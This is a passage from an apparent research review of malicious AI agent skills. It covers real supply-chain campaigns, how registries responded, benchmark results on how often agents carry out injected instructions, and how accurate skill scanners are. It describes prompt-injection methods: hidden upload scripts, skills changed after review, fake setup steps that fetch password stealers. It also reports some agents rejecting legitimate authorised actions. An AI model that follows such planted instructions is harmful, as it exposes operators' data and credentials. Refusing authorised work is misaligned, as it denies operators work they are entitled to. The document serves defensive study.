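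Of the 487 repositories, 413 are skill forks and 74 contain something else, so the total isn't a count of malicious skills. It doesn't measure the number of victims either, because someone can fork a project without running it, and one listing can infect many people who never fork anything. Bots made 50 copies of the fake game, and it is unclear how many of the 413 skill forks came from real people. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, a total that AIR's researchers suspect the attacker inflated.

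The publisher's account has been deleted, but the forks remained. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one fake was still listed on skills.sh on 29 November, three days after AIR's disclosure. The page displayed an installation command and passing results from three security audits. AIR advises anyone who installed a fake to reinstall Windows and then use a clean device to change every password and token stored on the infected computer.

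### Skills that change after review

The ClawHavoc skills were harmful from the day they appeared, so a careful enough check could have stopped them. But a skill that was safe when reviewed can become harmful later if the publisher updates its files or changes a web page that the skill tells the agent to read.

#### The Paperclip clones

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the research team of the security company Zenity, traces a change of this kind almost day by day. On 2 July 2026, an account called karli-paperclip created a look-alike of the GitHub organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the entire project. The registry skills.sh first recorded installations of the copied skills on 5 July, when the skill files were still identical to the legitimate ones.

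Malicious code entered the surrounding project the next day, but the skills stayed clean until 11 July, when the attacker added a setup document to them. An agent that followed it would download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys from more than 100 possible file locations. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

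The listings kept their names and installation counts throughout. On the day of the change, the leading clone ranked eighth on the registry's list of trending skills. A new user would have seen a popular skill with several days of history, all from before the malicious instructions were added.

Zenity noticed the clones late on 1 August and reported them. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours. By then the malicious instructions had been available for about three weeks. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI seems to have been better monitored. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the packages contained the password-stealing code itself, while the skills contained instructions for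 fetching it.

By 2 August the counters for the clones totalled more than 1.7 million installations. Zenity warns that these are not unique users and that it doesn't know the number of victims. Its figures also suggest that the total counts most installations several times, presumably because people usually installed all six clones together. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installations and the six together showed 46,600, an average of about 7,770, so the counters were almost identical. If that pattern continued, 1.7 million corresponds to about 280,000 installations of the whole set, including repeat and automated ones.

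Even with the set installed, the setup instructions also ran only if the agent opened the setup document and followed it, which it would do mainly when somebody asked it to install or start Paperclip. Someone who already had the genuine program might never have triggered that step. Zenity therefore advises treating a computer as compromised if the malicious program ran, and otherwise as exposed and in need of checking. The early, harmless copies make little difference to the total, since most installations came after 11 July.

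#### AIR's staged test

AIR, the company that later disclosed TrojanPony, tested the same weakness in June with its own skill, brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill's final effect was deliberately harmless, as it only collected the user's email address.

The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes how AIR distributed a fake skill. AIR submitted it to a public collection of 156 skills, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. The collection had about 36,000 stars on GitHub, so the skill benefited from a reputation that other people had earned. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. The skill linked to an outside page, which AIR changed after the maintainers and scanners had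 reviewed the skill and many people had installed it.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The Next Web notes that this number comes from AIR alone and nobody has independently confirmed it. Anyone can look up a contribution to a public collection, but only AIR can see how many agents contacted its server. Since the skill collected email addresses, AIR could presumably count distinct ones, which would be much better evidence than a download counter. The Next Web doesn't say whether AIR arrived at the 26,000 figure this way.

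The test is good evidence that a skill can change its effect after passing review, as the Paperclip clones did, but weaker evidence of how much damage a criminal could do this way. AIR claims it could have taken full control of every agent, but it only collected email addresses. The outcome of a real attack would have depended on each agent's permissions and on whether the model followed the new instructions.

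#### Changes that need no new installation

The Moltbook skill, described earlier, is openly designed to replace its own instructions. Any review of it is soon out of date, so its safety depends on the security of the Moltbook website.

The security company Wiz disclosed on 2 February that Moltbook's database had exposed 1.5 million login tokens and 35,000 email addresses, according to a timeline in Antiy's report. Antiy labels the timeline as AI-generated, so its details need some caution. According to the timeline, an attacker could have used the tokens to hijack agents. It doesn't mention that anyone could have altered the skill's text, which would have been a more serious kind of breach. The much smaller number of email addresses suggests that far fewer than 1.5 million people were behind those agents.

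Four skills show how the changes differ:

| Skill | What changed or could change | Who would get the change |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip clones | A document in the skill's own files | Anyone who installed or updated after 11 July |
| brand-landingpage | A web page the skill linked to | Anyone whose agent opened the page afterwards |
| money-radar | The publisher's online list of financial products | Existing users, at their next financial question |
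| Moltbook | The skill's instructions | Existing users, within hours |

The Next Web repeats the common recommendation to pin versions, meaning to keep using one exact version of a skill until somebody has checked the next. An operator who had pinned a Paperclip clone before 11 July would have kept the harmless setup files, if the agent program enforced the pin. Pinning would not have helped with brand-landingpage or money-radar, because the outside page could change while the files on the operator's computer stayed the same. For Moltbook, a pin would have to stop the skill from doing what its publisher designed it to do.

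Pinning also prevents a skill from receiving fixes. Many of the leaks that Chen and colleagues found were honest mistakes that developers later corrected, and an operator who never updated would keep the faulty version. Repeating the review after each update solves this problem, but the review covers only the skill's own files unless the reviewer also checks what they link to.

### How the registries responded

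ClawHub's first response was weak. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reports that most of the malicious skills were still online and that the registry's maintainer admitted it could not be secured. ClawHub's operators had removed most of the skills by 5 February, but Antiy found that 60 packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads between them.

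OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, also added a button for reporting skills. Each logged-in user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three users had reported. Reporting was useful against a single bad listing but far too slow against mass uploads. Hiding all 677 packages from hightower6eu would have taken at least 102 users filing 20 reports each, whereas an administrator could delete the account. Three users could also hide a competitor's honest skill. Antiy calls the measures necessary but far from sufficient.

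ClawHub then began checking skills automatically with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and a checker called ClawScan. According to Unit 42, ClawHub blocks downloads of skills flagged as malicious. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also run an analysis tool on every skill and document what each one does.

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked despite its new checks, among them money-radar and the token-launch skill letssendit. Two others, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the charting service TradingView. They used the same kind of fake installation step as ClawHavoc but delivered a different password stealer from a new server. One had passed ClawHub's automatic audit, and the other had no audit result. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported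 them.

Five skills are too few to measure how well the checks worked, and the April survey by Zhao and colleagues found far more malicious skills on the registry. The two TradingView skills are more informative because they used a method that Koi had described in detail three and a half months earlier. Attackers were also still using a server from the original campaign for new skills more than three months after its disclosure.

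Registries have acted quickly when a researcher gave them a specific list. Vercel and GitHub acted on the Paperclip clones in less than 12 hours, and ClawHub removed the first clawhub skill within a day or so of Snyk identifying it. Registries have been less reliable at finding copies nobody has reported to them, as clawdhub1 and the surviving TrojanPony listing suggest. Zenity warns that copies of the Paperclip instructions may remain in other repositories, in sites that index skills, and on users' computers.

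### Downloads, victims and who is counting

Companies that sell security products supplied almost all the figures for these campaigns:

| Campaign or test | Reported reach | Company and product |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | 341, 824 or 1,184 malicious skills | Koi, control of installed software; Antiy, antivirus |
| clawdhub | 7,743 downloads, then nearly 100 installations | Snyk, code and skill scanners |
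| Paperclip clones | Over 1.7 million installations, with repeats | Zenity, security for AI agents |
| AIR's staged test | About 26,000 agents | AIR, a managed skill marketplace |
| TrojanPony | 487 repositories | AIR |

The companies behind these reports often have a direct commercial interest. Koi's report introduces a skill that checks other skills against Koi's database, and AIR ends its account of the staged test by promoting its marketplace. Zenity (2026) launched a free skill-analysis service, AI Total, alongside its findings. Koi and Unit 42 are also less independent of each other than they appear. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which now lists Koi's product among its own, and Unit 42 cites Koi's figures as background.

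There is good evidence that the campaigns happened. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, several companies traced the malware to the same server, and Vercel and GitHub, which had nothing to gain from the publicity, removed the Paperclip clones. The headline numbers deserve more doubt, because a company selling protection has an incentive to lead with the largest number available. Zenity itself explains the limits of its 1.7 million figure.

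None of these reports states how many operators lost data. The clearest sign of a real victim is in the TrojanPony case, where the 20 hijacked repositories belong to one developer, and one of them has 3,300 stars. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker used the developer's stolen GitHub token to add the malware and a file that sends the projects' secrets to a Telegram chat. It does not say how the attacker got the token, so a malicious skill is only one possible cause of the theft.

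## Laboratory tests of agents given malicious skills

Researchers can rarely tell from a recovered malicious skill whether an agent would have followed its instructions. They can test this by installing a malicious skill in a test environment, giving the agent an ordinary task and recording what it does. In published tests, agents carried out the harmful part in anywhere from under 10% to over 85% of cases, depending on the model, the agent program and where the harmful part appeared in the skill.

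### The first demonstration

In October 2025, eight days after Anthropic introduced skills, three researchers published *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*. They took Anthropic's skill for editing presentations and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it made the change, ran the script and reported that it had made a backup.

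Claude Code asked for permission several times, and the researchers chose the option to allow the action and not ask again. They approved Python commands, which the agent needed to edit the slide. The backup script was also a Python command, so the upload usually went ahead without another prompt.

In Anthropic's web application, network restrictions blocked the same skill's upload. The researchers then got Claude to display a link that contained a password from one of the slides. The password would have reached an outsider only if the user had opened the link.

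The paper shows that the attack was possible with a popular agent and a realistic task, but it reports no success rates.

### Skill-Inject

The same researchers, joined by Luca Beurer-Kellner of Snyk, then built a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that others can rerun. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) adds harmful instructions to 23 skills and pairs them with ordinary tasks, for a total of 202 cases. The paper calls 76 of these obvious because they contain an instruction that no agent should ever carry out, such as locking the user's files and deleting the originals. The other 126 are contextual, meaning that the instruction, such as uploading every edited file to a backup server, could be legitimate in some workplaces.

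Each agent ran in an isolated container. Another language model then examined the agent's answer, the files it left behind and a log of its commands. An attack counted as successful if there was evidence that the agent had carried out the harmful instruction, not just read it.

| Model | Obvious cases | Contextual cases | Contextual cases, with a rule against the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 75.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% |
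| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.1% | 59.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.6% | 30.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 32.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.0% | 46.0% | 42.4% |

The paper's text gives a higher range, 41% to 79%, for contextual cases without a rule. This doesn't match the paper's full table and may come from an earlier version of the test.

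Surprisingly, seven of these eight models carried out the obvious attacks more often than the contextual ones. The likely reason is that "obvious" describes an attack's effect, so an obvious attack can still be hard to spot. Some were in scripts with harmless-sounding names, while the contextual figures above cover only text in SKILL.md. When Schmotz and colleagues compared the two forms, attacks in scripts succeeded more often than attacks in SKILL.md text, both for obvious attacks (62.8% against 53.7%) and for contextual ones (71.8% against 53.8%). In many cases the model had run the script without checking it.

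An agent may have a low attack rate because it stops partway through a task and never reaches the harmful step, rather than because it is cautious. In the contextual test, Haiku 4.5 completed only 64.8% of the users' own tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5. The researchers give a similar explanation for GPT-4, an older model that had the lowest attack rate and also completed the fewest tasks. Many of the skill files were too long for it.

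Success rates for single attempts also understate the risk from a skill that someone uses every day. When the researchers repeated the obvious attacks with different skills, tasks and positions in the file, between 72% (Haiku 4.5) and 97% (Sonnet 4.5) of them succeeded at least once, depending on the model.

The benchmark covers eight kinds of harm. Data theft is the largest, with 26 instructions, followed by biased or manipulated output with 19 and lasting unauthorised access with 13. The researchers do not report success rates for each kind.

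### Tests of later models

In *SKILLHARM*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mostly newer models and reported rates by kind of harm. Their benchmark has 879 cases based on 71 skills. In 687 cases, the harm occurs as soon as the agent uses the skill. In the other 192, the first use quietly changes the skill's files, and the harm occurs the next time the agent uses it. To determine whether each attack had succeeded, they used a program rather than a language model to check for its effect, such as private data arriving at a test server.

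| Model | Agent program | Immediate harm | Immediate harm, if the agent used the harmful file | Explicit refusal (immediate cases) | Delayed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 27.4% | 41.3% | 37.8% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenCode | 48.8% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 32.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | OpenCode | 52.0% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 52.4% | 62.6% | 25.3% | 51.6% |
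| Qwen-3.6 27B | OpenCode | 53.9% | 68.4% | 5.8% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 63.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 81.4% | 85.6% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 86.3% | 90.7% | 2.8% | 69.3% |

Many attacks failed because the agent never opened or ran the harmful file. Opus 4.7 has by far the lowest rate of delayed harm, at 9.4%, but the rate is 41.5% in cases where it used that file. Its low overall rate therefore depends heavily on which files it happened to open. Ning and colleagues conclude from this that agents that become better at using skills may also carry out more attacks, unless their safeguards improve too.

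Agents explicitly refused much less often when the harm was delayed, probably because nothing visibly harmful happens during the first use. Sonnet 4.6 refused in 25.3% of the immediate cases and 2.1% of the delayed ones, while Kimi K2.6 refused in 20% and 0%, respectively.

Results also depend on the agent program. Opus 4.7's rate for delayed harm rose from 9.4% in Claude Code to 39.5% in OpenCode, while GPT-5.4's fell from 69.3% in Codex to 50% in OpenCode. A model's rate in one program may therefore be far from its rate in another.

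The gap in attack success rates between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Opus 4.7 wrote the attacks. In a smaller comparison, attacks written by Opus 4.7 succeeded 28.6 percentage points more often against GPT-5.4 than against Sonnet 4.6. When GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the difference was smaller but still large, at 18.6 points.

#### Rates by kind of harm

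The immediate cases cover twelve kinds of harm. The table lists four of them, then the rates for attacks that began in a document and for attacks in a script the skill already used.

| | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 27B | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 19.6% | 31.4% | 17.6% | 51.0% | 76.5% | 82.4% |
| False or misleading output | 29.8% | 72.3% | 59.6% | 78.7% | 70.2% | 72.3% |
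| Changing unrelated files | 27.5% | 65.2% | 56.5% | 71.0% | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| Sending the attacker's messages to others | 17.3% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 65.4% | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| All attacks through documents | 20.8% | 46.9% | 51.9% | 59.7% | 82.9% | 88.7% |
| All attacks through existing scripts | 69.6% | 88.0% | 66.3% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 70.7% |

Ning and colleagues conclude that agents resist data theft better than most other harms. This is clearly true of Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen-3.6 27B. But the two OpenAI models sent data out in more than three quarters of the data theft cases, and falsified results slightly less often. Each kind of harm has only about 57 cases on average, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

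Models differed much less on attacks in scripts than on attacks in documents. Opus 4.7 carried out about 20% of the attacks that began in documents and GPT-5.4 nearly 90%, but both carried out about 70% of the attacks in existing scripts. In these tests, agents often trusted a skill's scripts and ran them without reading them. The cautious and compliant models therefore differed mainly in how they treated written instructions, so choosing a cautious model gives an operator much less protection against a malicious script than against a malicious document.

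GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed harmful documents more readily than harmful scripts, contrary to the paper's general claim that scripts are more effective.

Six of the agents still completed the user's task in 48% of the successful immediate attacks. In those cases the operator would have received correct work, like someone using the recovered email skill with the hidden recipient.

### Whether newer models refuse more

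Newer models do not consistently resist these attacks better. In Skill-Inject, Gemini 3 Flash carried out 67.6% of the contextual attacks, compared with 37.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, since the newer model also completed many more of the users' tasks. OpenAI's models improved slightly. The attack success rate was five points lower for GPT-5.2-Codex than for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Skill-Inject, and five points lower for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in the later benchmark's immediate cases.

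The two benchmarks used different cases, so their scores can't be compared directly. GPT-5.2 scored 30.2% in one and GPT-5.4 scored 86.3% in the other, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI's models became three times as vulnerable.

Anthropic reports progress against prompt injection in general. In its June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5 (a report on the model's testing), Anthropic describes the model as a safer agent than Sonnet 4.6, especially against prompt injection. Earlier that month, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models. That last result concerns a different problem, because a person who installs a malicious skill has usually made an innocent request.

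These results are encouraging but may apply only partly to skills, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. The attacks that Ning and colleagues tested worked even though most of the models had already been trained to resist prompt injection.

The Skill-Inject rates are for models released by early 2026, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the later benchmark are Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so none of these percentages is for a current flagship.

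### Warnings and approvals

In Skill-Inject, adding a policy to the system prompt protected some models but not others. The policy forbade the kind of action the attack required, such as transferring files to unapproved destinations. The success rate of contextual attacks fell from 30.2% to 6.5% on GPT-5.2 and from 26.6% to 7.2% on Opus 4.5. It changed little on Gemini 3 Pro and rose from 37.4% to 41% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

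A more general warning helped less. Ning and colleagues told agents that skills might contain malicious instructions and to disregard anything that conflicted with the user's task. Nearly all the agents still carried out more than 70% of the attacks. The researchers had picked the attacks that worked best without a warning, so this figure isn't comparable with the rates for the whole benchmark. But the contrast with Skill-Inject suggests that a specific rule works better than general advice to be careful. An operator can write some specific rules in advance, such as a list of approved servers, but can't foresee every attack.

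In another version of the Skill-Inject test, the system prompt stated that the action was authorised, so the correct response was to carry it out. Gemini 3 Flash did so more often, as intended, in 85.6% of cases. Opus 4.5 did so in only 1.4%, far less often than with no policy. In the published examples, it treated the permission as part of an attack. This protects against forged authorisation but would also obstruct legitimate actions, such as backing up data to a company's real server.

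Ning and colleagues also tried having a second model approve or block each action. In the immediate cases, GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% of successful attacks but blocked 42% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 missed 36% and blocked 26%. The paper describes the blocked runs without a successful attack as normal, but some may have contained an attack that failed for another reason, and blocking those would not have been a mistake.

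Caution can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, even without a second model. Opus 4.7 completed 61.4% of users' tasks with clean skills and 47.6% with poisoned ones, probably in part because it rejected useful instructions along with the harmful ones.

There is much less evidence about human approval. Both benchmarks ran agents automatically, so the best example is still the October 2025 demonstration, in which permission for one Python command also covered the upload.

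### Flagged flaws and exploited flaws

A flaw in a skill matters only if an attacker can make the agent reach it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often this happens with flaws that skill authors introduced by mistake, but did not study malicious skills. In their scenario, the attacker controls only something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

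The researchers scanned all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. A flagged flaw is one that their scanning program reported. A confirmed flaw is one that a person judged to be real after reading the code. An exploited flaw is one through which an attacker's command actually ran in a test. For code that could let an outsider run commands, the numbers fall quickly:

| Stage | Skills |
|---|---|
| Flagged on the whole registry | 848 |
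| Confirmed by hand | 315 |
| Flagged skills in the test with a live agent | 200 |
| Confirmed flaws among those 200 | 70 |
| Agent ran the attacker's command | 97 |
| Command ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 |

The agent ran the attacker's command with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%), but 56 of those 97 had no real flaw. In nearly all the cases, the agent copied hostile text into the command meant to start the skill. The shell, the program that interprets commands, then ran the attacker's part before the skill started. Only 5% of the skills let the command through because of a flaw of their own.

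The 48.5% figure mostly reflects a problem in the agent program rather than in the flagged skills. When the researchers reran the 97 successful attacks, 92 worked again, but only 10 worked after they replaced the shell with a tool that passes text to the skill without interpreting it.

The confirmed flaws can still be exploited. In a separate test that fed hostile input directly to skills with flaws in their own code, 21 of 22 attacks worked. The 5% is a minimum, because another 18 skills lacked a software component and could not finish the test. The live agent used gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model. A newer one might recognise more attacks, or complete more of the steps an attack needs.

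The paper's title distinguishes risks carried over from ordinary software from risks new to agents. One carried-over risk is outdated software inside a skill. Li, Guo and colleagues found 1,555 skills that depended on a software version with a publicly known vulnerability, but input from the agent could reach the vulnerable part in only 47 of them (3%). None of the 14 cases they tried in the sandbox worked.

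Risky installation instructions are partly a new problem because the agent reads them in SKILL.md and may act on them. The researchers estimate that 910 skills have such instructions in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 that have them in separate installation scripts, which an agent program does not run automatically. Secrets printed in a skill's output also enter the agent's context. A hand check of 433 flagged skills confirmed 22 such leaks, and sampling suggested about 125 more.

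### Skills that are harmful only together

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, from September 2026, contains 213 validated cases in which harm appeared only when several skills ran together. A reviewer who judges each skill separately could therefore be right about every one and still approve a harmful set. Installing a new skill can also make an earlier review incomplete. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

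### From the laboratory to real operators

Laboratory tests are good for establishing cause. The researchers know what they added to the skill, so if a private file arrives at their test server, they can trace why. They can also give several models the same cases, which allows a much fairer comparison than relying on the incidents that happen to become public.

The tests can't measure how often operators suffer harm. GPT-5.4's 86.3% is a share of prepared cases, in which someone had already installed a harmful skill and asked for a task that used it. Ning and colleagues also placed the harmful material only in files that agents opened fairly often during normal work. Many real malicious skills have few users or never run. But Schmotz and colleagues point out that a real attacker could achieve a higher success rate than theirs by tailoring an attack to one model.

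The tests also do not show how operators would react. An operator might notice a strange address in an approval prompt, or might have stopped reading the prompts by then.

The harms also differ from those in recovered samples. Most of the recovered skills in *MalSkillBench* rely on a fake prerequisite, and in ClawHavoc the user usually installed it. How often that works depends mainly on the user, so compliance rates from the two benchmarks do little to help estimate it.

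Falsified results are much more common in the laboratory than among recovered skills. The high success rates suggest that difficulty is not the reason. Attackers may prefer passwords and wallets, which are easier to turn into money, or researchers may be missing skills that change a figure without contacting any server.

The closest match is the presentation skill. The altered copy that *Do Not Mention This to the User* recovered in January 2026 has the same design as the October 2025 demonstration, including the supposed backup script. It may have been copied from the demonstration, since the researchers behind that work published their code on GitHub and the registries in the survey mainly index public GitHub repositories. If so, at least one of the survey's 157 confirmed malicious skills began as a research demonstration. An outsider can't easily check this because the survey withholds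 the locations of its samples.

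## How accurately scanners identify malicious skills

A scanner is a program that inspects a skill, usually before installation, and reports whether it is safe. In published tests, scanners that catch most malicious skills also tend to flag many harmless ones. The same scanner can also do well in one test and badly in another.

Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills that the scanner flags. A scanner can have high recall without being able to tell malicious skills from harmless ones. *MalSkillBench* tested Attention Tracker, a tool for detecting prompt injection, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and the tool flagged all of them. Its recall and false-alarm rate were therefore both 100%, and its precision was 49.6%, the same as the share of malicious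 skills in the test set.

### Three ways to inspect a skill

Pattern matching compares a skill's files with a list of known signs of malicious code, such as code that reads saved passwords or a program that antivirus companies have already identified as malicious. It takes less than a second per skill and can point to the exact line that matched. It works well when an attack leaves a recognisable trace, but it can't determine what a line is for. *Do Not Mention This to the User* looked at false alarms from one such tool, Cisco's Skill Scanner, which had flagged dummy passwords in test files, routine commands for clearing a software cache, and a standard Python function because its name resembled that of a dangerous one.

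A scanner can also use a language model to read SKILL.md and the scripts together. In principle, the model can detect that a weather skill has no reason to open the operator's access keys, however the publisher words the instruction. But legitimate skills also install helper programs, run commands and request login tokens, so the model must judge whether a skill is malicious, and results vary by model. *MalSkills* tested its detector with five models. Recall ranged from 70% to 95%, and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 24%.

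Scanners that use a language model also take longer, between 7 and 97 seconds per skill in *SKILLLITE*'s tests. At 97 seconds per skill, a registry would need about 112 days to check 100,000 skills one at a time.

Running the skill in a sandbox, as the January survey did, shows what it does and can provide direct evidence, such as a decoy key leaving the container. But a skill that waits for some condition before it acts may look harmless.

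Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured how much a sandbox improves detection. Their test agent skips dangerous steps and records why, so some of the evidence is about steps that the skill called for but the agent didn't run. On 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, adding the sandbox record to a language model's reading of the skill raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.70 to 0.85, and including pattern matches raised it to 0.89. The full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the 60 harmless ones. The test is small, but it supports using several kinds of evidence together.

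### What pattern matching misses

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how pattern matching performs on different kinds of attack in *SkillsMetric*. They built 266 malicious skills covering 16 attack types, mostly by inserting harmful material into real skills, and added 2,000 harmless ones. Their scanner scores each skill from 0 to 100 based on suspicious terms, unusual data, the path that data takes through the code, and mismatches between the description and the code. A score of 25 or more counts as a detection. The scanner doesn't run the skill or use a language model.

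The scanner caught 166 of the 266 malicious skills, or 62%. It found 93% of the skills that sent data out, because reading a secret and then uploading it is visible in the code. It found only five of the 12 prompt injections and none of the 11 skills that destroyed files. Code that deletes a folder looks the same whether the purpose is to tidy up or to destroy someone's work. Several types had a dozen samples or fewer, so these rates are rough.

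The team also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 150 of the code-based attacks and checked whether its output mentioned a threat. It did in 69% of cases, close to the scanner's 67.5% on this kind of attack. The scanner did better on data hidden inside other data (93% against 56%), while Claude did better on attacks that ran a ready-made program (84% against 42%). Claude sometimes mentioned a threat but still carried out part of the task.

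The paper reports 63% precision from a single run and 89% from cross-validation (repeated tests on different parts of the data), with almost the same recall in both. It doesn't explain the difference in precision. The 63% figure implies about 96 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless skills.

### Comparisons on larger test sets

*MalSkillBench* is the broadest comparison of scanners built for skills. It contains 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 27 from the test files of existing scanners, and 3,214 that a language model generated to cover attacks rarely seen in public. The researchers ran each generated skill in a container and kept it only if they found evidence of the intended attack. The benchmark also contains 4,000 harmless skills that were among ClawHub's most downloaded.

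| Scanner | Recall | Precision | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 (23%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 (37%) |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 (16%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 78.5% | 384 (10%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 (2%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 (0.1%) |

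VirusTotal's low count of four false alarms is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's security screening. That screening includes VirusTotal, so skills it flagged were less likely to be in the set. Sentry's high recall may also be somewhat inflated. For attacks written in prose, the researchers accepted a generated skill if the test agent recognised the attack and refused, which probably favours attacks that a language model can spot.

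Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of prompt injection attacks and more than 91% of every kind of harm, so the detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. Other scanners did have such a gap. AI-Infra-Guard caught 36% of the skills that made an agent insert false or biased content into its answers, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32%. An operator relying on either scanner would have had little protection against this category, which is the closest to an altered action.

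The ranking of scanners changes almost completely when only the 703 skills from ClawHub are counted. VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls to 74%. Most of those 703 skills deliver malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the ones that do, but only three of the 33 classed as credential theft. VirusTotal is therefore useful against campaigns like ClawHavoc, but a clean result from it is weak evidence that a skill doesn't steal keys with its own script.

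*SKILLLITE* compared its own scanner, which uses a small language model that can run on an ordinary computer, with several others on three test sets. The first is MalSkillBench. The second, SkillTrustBench, has 2,863 malicious and 1,643 harmless skills. The third combines the 157 malicious skills from the January survey with 299 harmless ones. Each cell gives the share of malicious skills caught, then the share of harmless skills flagged.

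| Scanner | MalSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | January survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILLLITE | 87% / 5% | 96% / 5% | 74% / 5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91% / 23% | 90% / 24% | 87% / 17% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 91% / 46% | 95% / 44% | 82% / 26% |
| Cisco, rules only | 26% / 12% | 71% / 14% | 7% / 4% |
| SkillWard | 61% / 1% | 82% / 0.5% | 7% / 0.3% |

SKILLLITE has the best balance in a comparison run by its makers. They gave most of the competing scanners the same small model, which makes the comparison fairer in one way but probably handicaps tools designed for larger models. Cisco's scanner flagged 46% of MalSkillBench's harmless skills in this comparison, but 37% when the benchmark's team ran it with a different model.

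The last column also needs careful reading because 85 of the 157 malicious skills came from one publisher's template. A scanner that fails to recognise that template can't score above 46%, even if it catches all the others.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

About half the skills in a typical test set are malicious. The share on a real registry is usually far smaller, so a skill flagged there is more likely to be a false alarm.

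A registry of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones at close to the rate confirmed in the January survey. A scanner that catches 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would flag about 155 of the 160 malicious skills and about 1,997 of the 99,840 harmless ones. Only 155 of its 2,152 alarms would be correct, a precision of about 7%.

Now suppose 12% of the skills are malicious, as in Koi's audit of ClawHub at the start of February:

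| | 160 malicious skills | 12,000 malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 155 | 11,640 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,997 | 1,760 |
| Alarms that are right | 7% | 87% |
| Malicious skills missed | 5 | 360 |

The scanner performs equally well on both registries and raises a similar number of false alarms, but the second registry has 75 times as many malicious skills. On the first registry, an alarm still raises the chance that a skill is malicious from about one in 600 to one in 14, but somebody has to examine roughly 14 flagged skills for each malicious one.

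These assumptions are also generous, because no scanner in either table above reached both 97% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. At the rates the Sentry scanner had on MalSkillBench, the first registry would get about 23,500 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them would be correct.

#### The 99.6% and 1.1% figures

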